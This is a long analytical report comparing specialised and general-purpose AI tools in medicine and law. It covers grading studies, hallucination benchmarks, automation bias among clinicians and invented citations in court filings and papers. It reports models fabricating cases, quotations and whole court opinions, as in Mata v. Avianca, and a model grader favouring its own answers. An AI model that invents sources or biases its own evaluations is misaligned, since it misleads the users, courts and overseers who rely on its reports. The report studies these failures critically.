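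A 25-point lead on accuracy measures how much more often graders preferred one tool's answers, not how many fewer errors it made. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, graders preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 45% of the time and GPT-5.5's about 15%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%. A grader may also call an answer "somewhat better" because it is more precise, even if neither answer is false. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that graders called "much better", the lead on accuracy fell to about 10 points.

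The graders also worked quickly, taking a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and judge them on five criteria. A specialist can spot an outdated treatment in that time but can't check a dozen claims against the cited papers, so this study is no better than the first at finding plausible falsehoods.

The results for sources are odd for a related reason. Graders in the main test saw no citations, yet still judged which answer had better sources and was easier to check. They presumably relied on the guidelines and trials named in the text. Graders who rated the same pair of answers agreed little better than chance on ease of checking, so the second column is better evidence on that criterion. OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking more than doubled when its citations were visible.

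### Interests on both sides

According to Palmer, the second study began three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, when OpenEvidence asked Feng's group whether they would like to run another comparison. The company supplied the questions, emailed the survey, paid the doctors who responded and helped to design the data collection. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

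These precautions do less to prevent bias in the sample than in the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% of them completed the survey. Just over half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style. When Feng and colleagues pooled the answers with and without citations, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among account holders and 23 among other doctors. Familiarity may therefore have inflated the lead, but it doesn't explain all of it. The questions, answers and ratings are public, so anyone who doubts the grading can have other doctors repeat it.

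Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence accuses the NYU researchers of a conflict of interest of their own. It claims that they asked for programming access to its model to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. OpenEvidence has demanded a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by its results. The team first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it appeared, so the timing of publication is poor evidence of revenge.

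The company's more serious point is that NYU is developing its own clinical model. The paper's suggestion that hospitals build such models from their own data therefore matches NYU's plans. UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer Health, objects that nobody can reproduce the test on real queries. The researchers published their marking criteria and some sample questions, but not all the questions. Keeping the rest private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection was fair.

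### Why the results point in opposite directions

The obvious explanation is that each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. The 100 NYU questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT model, and the 620 came from people who had chosen OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general-purpose model for second opinions on tricky cases. If many doctors do the same, each set of questions favours the tool that the people asking them already found good at such questions.

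Oermann gives a more specific reason, which is that his colleagues' questions were short and those in Feng's study were far longer. This is doubtful, because Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 questions and none is longer than one sentence. One, for example, is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both groups also used questions from HealthBench. GPT-5.2 beat OpenEvidence by 25 points when AI models graded the answers against fixed criteria, but doctors who compared answers side by side preferred OpenEvidence on every criterion. The groups used different samples of HealthBench questions and different versions of most models, but the reversal suggests that the grading method matters at least as much as the questions.

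AI graders' bias towards their own kind doesn't fully explain this. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the doctors' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, but the AI graders generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best and disagreed mostly about the order of the other systems. The fixed criteria may have mattered more than the choice of grader, since an answer earns marks for including the listed points whether or not a doctor in a hurry would want them.

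The human graders differed too. Feng and colleagues matched each doctor to a specialty, whereas the NYU study had twelve graders and no known matching. A cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice that an answer about heart failure is out of date. The matching doesn't fully reflect real use, though. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, summarises a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of 271 million questions to the platform. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field. A specialist grader is a good judge of accuracy but may value different things from the person who needs the answer.

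Changes to the products may account for some of the reversal as well. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graders preferred to OpenEvidence in the first study but not in the second. The general-purpose models are unlikely to have got worse, but OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June. The studies also collected its answers differently. The NYU researchers copied them by hand from a web page, while Feng's group had programming access, which avoids cut-off text and broken formatting. Better formatting could have helped OpenEvidence a great deal, because its main weakness had been clarity.

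### Counting harmful errors

Both studies mainly measured doctors' opinions of the answers. A third test, NOHARM, comes closer to measuring dependability. ARISE, a research network with members at Stanford University, built it from more than 1,000 questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed the plausible recommendations and rated how much harm each would do. A system can fail by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something essential.

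Palmer reports results from July 2026 in which four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general-purpose models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%. The differences among the clinical tools were too small to be significant. The results exclude UpToDate Expert AI because its owner had not given the researchers programming access.

This is the best evidence so far that specialisation makes a clinical tool safer. NOHARM has many more cases than the NYU study had real queries, and it defines harm before anyone sees the answers. Most of the severe errors were omissions; a missing urgent referral would be one example. NOHARM's result conflicts with the notes of the NYU graders, who reported 12 safety-critical omissions by OpenEvidence and no more than four by any general-purpose model. NOHARM deserves more weight because those notes were optional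 and unplanned.

One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers noted that in an earlier version of NOHARM, a clinical model beat the best general-purpose model by only a very narrow margin. Before the July results, the ARISE researchers had tested the major clinical tools by hand on 100 of the cases, sent each company its own results, and published some sample cases and the marking scheme. The July results call for caution because the companies may have used this feedback to make their tools safer in general, or only better at this kind of test. Testing the tools on new cases that no company has seen would help to distinguish the two.

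NOHARM also does not measure invented facts separately. The most direct evidence on them concerns OpenEvidence's citations. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references in its answers to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors. General-purpose models did worse on HalluHard, where about 6% or 7% of citations on research questions were wrong even with web search. The questions and methods differ, so the gap is only suggestive. Lotan and colleagues also did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims. On HalluHard, citations that failed to support the claim were more common than wrong citations.

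Medical exam questions can no longer separate specialised tools from general-purpose ones. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced a research model called Darwin, which answered all 660 questions on a MedQA test correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% on the same questions, or about two wrong answers. OpenEvidence also reports that Darwin beat the general-purpose models on the NOHARM benchmark, but it ran the comparison itself. Most doctors can't use Darwin, which is open only to selected institutions and researchers.

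### Law: the early tools

Legal publishers made the same promise earlier and more boldly, with some advertising their tools as hallucination-free, and researchers tested it sooner. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it.

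By this measure Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. But the specialised tools could search large collections of cases, while GPT-4 had to answer from memory. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a legal database from the benefit of whatever else the publishers had done. All of the versions tested are now obsolete.

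General-purpose assistants then gained web search, and the difference narrowed. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT with web search to three legal research products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four were about 80% accurate. The legal products were somewhat better at citing suitable authorities, as one would expect from tools with access to better collections of legal sources. The report did not cover Lexis or Westlaw.

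Thomson Reuters has since published its own test of its assistant, CoCounsel Legal. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), a company vice-president describes how experienced lawyers reviewed the assistant's work on 50 complex tasks. One was to read an antitrust complaint, research the law and write the client a memo on possible defences. The average task would take a lawyer six hours, and CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes. The reviewers preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

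That is impressive, but they did not prefer it on slightly more than 60%, and Alexander doesn't say how many of those answers contained something false. He gives no hallucination rate and no result for a general-purpose model on the same tasks, so the test can't show whether the specialised product is more dependable. His account of the errors is more useful. The company's test separates invented cases from real ones that don't support the statement they accompany, and both from missing citations and faulty reasoning. Lawyers would learn far more from published rates for each type of error than from the 40% figure.

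### Law: no credit for work with a serious falsehood

The most current independent comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, whose leaderboard includes models from November 2026. It has 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of legal practice. In a typical task, the model reads the contracts of a company for sale and reports which ones the sale would affect. Three AI judges check the resulting document against a list of criteria. The score is the average share of judges who find that the document meets every criterion, or zero if it contains a material hallucination.

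OpenAI offers both a general-purpose model and a legal version, which makes the comparison unusually direct. The legal version, Astra for Law 6.2, apparently adds an index for searching legal sources. The table compares both with some other general-purpose models, each at its highest settings unless its name indicates otherwise.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
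|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 13.3% | 92.5% | 0.03 | $3.86 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Astra for Law has the best score of any model, but its lead over the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra is only about seven tasks out of 120. With so few tasks, chance alone could move either score by about seven percentage points. The evidence that Astra for Law hallucinates less is weaker still. It produced about four material hallucinations in the whole test, compared with about seven for GPT-6.2 Astra at the same setting. At the slightly lower "High" setting, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Astra for Law's hallucination rate.

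The general-purpose models differ from one another much more than these two do. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model near the top of the leaderboard, but it produced roughly 50 times as many material hallucinations as the best OpenAI models. A lawyer who picked a tool for its thoroughness might well choose the one that makes serious false claims most often. Judging by these figures, the choice of underlying model affects dependability far more than whether the product is branded for legal work.

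A task counts only if everything is right, so scores can be this low even when models meet more than 90% of the criteria. If a document had to meet 27 independent criteria and had a 94.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only about 21% of the time. Most failures are therefore incomplete or imperfect work, and few of the OpenAI models' failures involve a material hallucination. A missing point and an invented one lower the score equally, though they are very different problems for a lawyer who reviews the draft anyway.

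The test is less informative about whether tools state the law correctly, which is where specialised products should help most. Harvey describes each task as resting on a closed set of documents, and the hallucination check covers only those documents, so a good legal index gets little credit for preventing misstatements of the law. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tools also do not appear among the leading entries. Repeating Magesh and colleagues' test with current legal products and general-purpose models that can search would answer the question better than anything published since.

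### What the products have in common

OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, CoCounsel and Astra for Law are all language models that look things up. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers raised this about the clinical tools, saying the paper's original title could lead readers to think the researchers had compared language models with some other kind of software. The researchers changed the title. Neither OpenEvidence nor UpToDate discloses which model its product uses, and the researchers say this makes it hard to explain why the two underperformed. A "specialised" tool could be a general-purpose model with a medical library and different instructions.

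The advantages of such a product can also be temporary. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that general models often overtake smaller specialised ones once they are large enough to take in material from the specialty, as GPT-4 did with BloombergGPT. The NYU researchers say a well-chosen library and feedback from clinicians may count for more if general-purpose models start to improve more slowly. A hospital or law firm therefore needs a recent comparison that names the versions tested.

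None of these tests included a database that only returns existing text or a checker that applies fixed rules, so the results, including OpenEvidence's success in Feng's study, aren't evidence for or against such tools. Someone can look up a drug's maximum dose in a formulary without using a language model and get the dose its editors approved.

To compare a drug-interaction checker fairly with a language model, researchers would need a panel of pharmacologists to decide independently which combinations are dangerous. If they used the checker's own table as the answer key, the checker would be right by definition. They would also have to include recent drugs that the table might lack, and count missed interactions and false alarms separately, since a checker that warned about every pair of drugs would never miss a dangerous one. Repeating each question in different words would test the checker's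 main advantage, which is that the same list of drugs always produces the same warnings. A language model may well recognise more of the unusual interactions but give different answers to doctors who ask about the same drugs.

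## Can users catch the errors that remain?

Doctors and lawyers who use these products are supposed to check the answers, and developers of language models generally recommend it. If users caught every mistake, even a tool that erred on a fifth of questions would be safe, though slow to use. To do that, they would have to check every answer and recognise the wrong ones. Experiments mostly measure whether people recognise errors, while court records and research papers are better evidence of whether they check.

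### Doctors with partly wrong advice

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

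Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians with flawed advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three. They evidently didn't always follow the errors, but the bad advice lowered their accuracy on those cases by nearly 30 percentage points.

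According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. Half of the recommendations were wrong, which should also have made attentive physicians more suspicious than a good tool would.

Experience helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

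| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not see how much the radiologists' own skill mattered. Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when the AI was systematically biased. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. Both experiments tested suggestions about images rather than a language model's prose. The review describes it as plausible that fluent prose makes people more likely to defer, but found no study that tested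 this directly.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how many errors experts catch when checking is their whole task. A panel of AI models rated teaching videos, and the researchers planted wrong ratings among the correct ones. Experts then marked how much they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

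### Judging an answer by its prose

People who know little about a subject can judge an answer only by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

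The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result 50% of the time. The models' internal confidence did so 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% or 60% for participants who read the ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore left out much of the model's information about which answers were doubtful. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

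On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so overriding it slightly lowered accuracy.

The models in this study are now obsolete, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. They also told participants not to look up the short answers, so the results apply to readers who judge an answer by how it sounds. Readers who look up the answer could do much better.

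### Invented cases in court

An invented court case is among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with access to court records can look it up, but people still cite invented cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which, with a few exceptions, a court found or implied that someone had relied on material AI had made up. It contained 2,334 cases by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but lawyers have made the same mistake.

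The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which led to the $5,000 fine in 2023. Two lawyers were opposing the airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations.

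When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two stood by them and submitted what purported to be copies of the opinions. They had gotten the copies from ChatGPT, which had invented the cases in the first place, and the copies contained more bogus citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm for failing to correct the record as well as for the original mistake. He fined them and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

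Lawyers using products made for legal work have made related mistakes. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reports that one of State Farm's outside lawyers wrongly believed her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. According to Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing invented cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

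The number of cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

He may well be right, but the database can't show whether he is. Nearly every entry is an error that the user missed and somebody else later caught. The database doesn't include mistakes that lawyers corrected before filing, or mistakes that the opponent and the court also missed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with a model. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 430 if there were a million such filings, and about one in 21,000 if there were fifty million. The fall in numbers is also better evidence about invented cases than about real cases that don't support the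 point they're cited for, because a court is much less likely to notice those.

### Invented references in research papers

Expert peer reviewers also miss invented references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, analysed 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Fortune (2026) gives the number of papers as at least 53. Both counts are about 1% of the papers analysed, and each paper had at least three reviewers.

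Other methods give different rates. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from the same year. Their count included real works with a substantially wrong list of authors, and they did not require the confirmation that GPTZero claims for its cases. Automatic checks raise many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education research and found that most suspicious references were ordinary citation errors or mismatched records. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers.

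In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references to known works. They estimated how many references models had invented from the rise in unmatched ones since late 2022, without judging each reference. By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three large collections of papers, and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts preprints in social science, law and the humanities. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for the whole of 2025. Most affected papers had a few scattered among real ones.

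They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. About 85% of the invented references were still there, so review removed only about 15%, which is very low. Few field studies measure how many errors review removes. Few reviewers probably look up every reference, though, so the low rate seems to reflect a failure to check more than an inability to recognize invented references.

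The 15% also leaves out whatever the authors removed before posting the preprint. In earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented 20% to 91% of the references they supplied. The much lower rates in papers could mean that authors catch most of the invented references or that they find most of their references without a model, and we can't tell which from the counts.

### Missing expertise and rare errors

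Looking up a reference takes no special knowledge, but judging a diagnosis does, and people often consult a tool because they lack that knowledge. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested the effect of showing physicians a model's list of possible diagnoses. The lists helped less experienced physicians significantly but didn't help specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased, so the physicians who gained the most from the model also depended the most on its being right.

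Similarly, arXiv preprints with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. This may be partly because people who know a field well notice unfamiliar titles, but newcomers may also use models more.

People also get worse at finding errors as the errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looking for particular items in a stream of data missed a larger share of them when there were fewer to find. In one experiment, the average person missed more than half when the items made up 10% of the stream. Pooling several people's judgements raised that miss rate, because a majority vote misses an item when most of the voters miss it. Organizations therefore can't count on extra reviewers to fix the problem.

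Some of this loss of vigilance is reasonable. Suppose a checker performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. In 1,000 answers from a tool that errs 20% of the time, the checker makes 88 justified objections and 80 unjustified ones. If the tool errs only 4% of the time, the checker makes about 18 justified objections and 96 unjustified ones. Someone whose suspicions are wrong five times out of six will probably start to ignore them. Some users check only results that look suspicious, according to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), so they miss plausible errors.

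It doesn't follow that a less accurate tool is safer. What matters is how many errors get through:

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share caught)

If one tool errs on 20% of answers and its user catches half of the errors, 10 errors per 100 answers go uncaught. If another tool errs on 4% and its user catches none, 4 go uncaught. To end up with fewer uncaught errors than the second user, the first would have to check all 100 answers and catch more than 80% of the errors. If the first user still catches only half, the less accurate tool does less harm only if its uncaught errors are, on average, less than 40% as harmful as the other tool's.

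Smaller improvements are less certain to help. If a tool errs on 6% of answers and users catch half of the errors, 3 errors per 100 answers go uncaught. If its successor errs on 4% and users stop checking, 4 go uncaught, even though the new model is more accurate. People may also ask a trusted tool more questions, or harder ones.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated this trade-off with figures for how much clinicians rely on AI. As the tool's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the average tendency to accept its advice rose by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors therefore fell, from 29% to 7% for beginners on simple tasks. This result depends on reliance rising so little, and a simulation can't show that real nurses would stay as careful with a tool that was right 99% of the time.

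### Making errors easier to catch

Checking can work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were probably favourable, because clinicians know what was said in conversations they took part in, and errors were too common for anyone to assume that a draft was fine. Reviewers had more trouble with omissions, which they could find only by remembering what ought to be there. Editing also took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation.

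Most people who consult a model don't know the answer, so designers have to give them another way to check it. One option is to link each claim to the exact passage that supports it. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. A direct link should help more than a link to a forty-page paper, because the reader can check the claim against the passage in a few seconds. This check would also expose the most common failure on HalluHard when models can search, which is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

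Links help users catch errors only if they lead to a useful source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search engines in 2025 and found all of them bad at citing news. For court cases, users don't have to depend on the model's links. Hicks describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that check AI's work against real court records. But an omitted statement has no link to check, which is a serious gap in medicine, where most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions.

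Designers can also make the model's uncertainty visible. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers became noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because most knew too little to find a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a doctor who can order a test or ring a colleague.

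General warnings also have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who were told that the AI could err later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. The difference is modest, and a notice that appears beside every answer doesn't help users decide which one to check.

A second system can do some of the checking. Russinovich and colleagues checked the references in one conference's papers for about four cents a paper. Comparing models with one another also works well. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that keeping only those that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. The filter presumably also discards real but obscure papers that only one model has learned, which are often the ones a specialist wants.

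Automatic checkers do less well on errors of substance. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers, but when the researchers planted 90 mistakes, it found only 60%.

A checker like that would cut a 4% error rate to 1.6%, and a user who caught half of the remaining errors would cut it to 0.8%. If the user stops looking because the software has already checked, the rate stays at 1.6%, only slightly better than the 2% the user would have reached without the checker. State Farm's lawyer relied on a check that did not exist. A product that listed the citations it had looked up, with a link to each court record, would have made the missing check obvious.

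## When a limited tool is the better choice

How much an uncaught error matters depends on what the answer is for. A wrong dose can kill a patient, while a wrong answer in a quiz costs a point. A short calculation can take this into account. Let a right answer be worth 1 point and a declined question 0, and let a wrong answer cost *L* points. If a tool gets a share *c* of questions right and a share *w* wrong, its value per question is

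value = *c* − *L* × *w*

The user has to supply *L*, the number of right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. AA-Omniscience's net score is the same formula with *L* set to 1, multiplied by 100.

### A bold tool and a cautious one

According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68.4 of every 100 questions right and about 22.1 wrong on version 1.1 of that test, while Gemini 4 Argon gets 48.3 right and about 2.2 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort is in between, with 58.3 right and about 4.8 wrong (its rounded scores imply 59 and 5, which are slightly less exact).

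| Cost of a wrong answer, *L* | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 57 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | −153 | 10 | 26 |
| 100 | −2,142 | −422 | −172 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon break even where the extra right answers are worth exactly as much as the extra wrong ones cost:

*L* = (68.4 − 48.3) / (22.1 − 2.2) = 20.1 / 19.9 ≈ 1.01

Fable 5.1 attempts about 40 more questions than Argon, and gets about 20 more right and 20 more wrong. The extra answers are therefore worth having only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

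Carbon beats both Fable 5.1 and Argon over a fairly wide range, from an *L* of about 0.6, where it overtakes Fable 5.1, to about 3.8, where Argon overtakes it. Choosing Argon over Fable 5.1 means giving up one right answer for each wrong one avoided, but choosing Carbon means giving up only ten to avoid seventeen. The trade-off can shrink further as models improve. A model with as many right answers as Fable 5.1 and as few wrong ones as Argon would be at least as good as any of the three at every *L*, so users would not have to choose among them.

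Declining every question is better than using a tool once *L* exceeds the tool's *c*/*w*, which is about 3 for Fable 5.1, 12 for Carbon and 22 for Argon. To be worth using, a tool must have an error rate below 1/(1 + *L*) among the questions it answers. That limit is about 9% for a user who puts *L* at 10 and about 1% for one who puts it at 100.

These models stand in for a bold tool and a cautious one. All three are general-purpose language models, so their scores don't show how a drug-interaction checker or other rule-based software would perform. The figures will also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 already leads the general ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

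Every published score assumes some value of *L*, though not always obviously. Harvey LAB-AA's rule amounts to an *L* of 0, because legal work with a material hallucination gets no credit and neither would a blank document. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives 10 of its 100 points to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5 to a low hallucination rate. Carbon earns about 10.3 of those 15 points, Argon about 9.6, and Fable 5.1 about 8.3, which is the same order as for an *L* between 1 and 3.8. Oddly, if Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred that it now declines, its points would fall slightly, because the hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator.

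### Chow's rule

The table compares finished tools, but whoever builds one has to decide which questions it should answer. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). He assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one, and *r*, a number between 0 and 1, to a refusal. The machine should answer only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − *r* of being right.

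The formula *r* = 1/(1 + *L*) converts between the two scales. The machine should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is about 91% for *L* = 10. Kalai and colleagues propose the same threshold for language models under another name.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine doesn't need an exact confidence estimate to decide whether to answer. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 80%, whether that chance is 88% or 96%. This helps with language models, whose stated probabilities are often poor. But a high *L* raises the threshold to a level where the estimates are hardest to test. At *L* = 100 the threshold is 99%, and developers would need many hundreds of marked answers to distinguish a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right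 98%.

Chow also showed that the rule gives the fewest refusals possible for a given error rate, and that a developer can calculate the error rate from the refusals alone, without marking any answers. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold from 91% to 90%. Each answer this lets through has a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong. If these answers cover 2% of all questions, the share of questions answered wrongly rises by about 0.19 percentage points.

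All of this depends on accurate confidence estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and that separate thresholds for different classes did better on satellite-type images. A medical tool could similarly use a stricter threshold for rare diseases, where it is likely to be overconfident.

Developers could also let users choose the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of this research, describes a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions refused as the penalty for refusing varies. With a curve for each model, a hospital and a quiz team could each find the point that suits them. A leaderboard that lists one accuracy and one hallucination rate per model shows only a single point on each curve.

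### What happens after a refusal

So far a refusal has been worth 0, as if the question simply went away. Usually somebody still needs an answer. The university slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe refusal as a prompt for another system or a human supervisor to investigate, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of refusing differs from question to question. In the simple formula, let *d* be the share of questions declined and *R* the average value of what happens next:

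value = *c* − *L* × *w* + *R* × *d*

If *L* is again 10, the questions the tool refuses go to an expert who is right 98% of the time, and 0.3 points are deducted per question for the expert's time, then *R* is 0.98 − 10 × 0.02 − 0.3, or 0.48. If the user guesses instead and is right 30% of the time, *R* is 0.3 − 10 × 0.7, or −6.7. The table gives the value per 100 questions and counts partly right answers as declined.

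| After a refusal | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more happens | −153 | 10 | 26 |
| An expert answers | −148 | 28 | 50 |
| The user guesses | −216 | −237 | −305 |

If the user is going to guess whenever the model doesn't answer, the order reverses and the bold model does the least harm. Its extra answers are right about half the time, which is poor when errors are this serious but better than the 30% the user would get by guessing. The value of a cautious tool therefore depends on what its users do when it doesn't answer.

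Sending all 100 questions straight to the expert would be worth 48 points. The row with the expert shows that consulting Argon first adds only two points to this, and consulting Carbon first lowers it. When a good expert is available and errors are serious, a tool is worth consulting first only if it is very dependable or the expert is expensive or slow. A cautious model may be more useful for deciding where to send a question. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models that know relatively little but seldom guess, since such models can efficiently pass questions to other tools.

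Delay can do harm, as a wrong answer can. At *L* = 10, Fable 5.1 becomes a better choice than Argon if the penalty for each refusal is more than about 4.5 points. That could easily be the case for a doctor who suspects meningitis and has no specialist to call.

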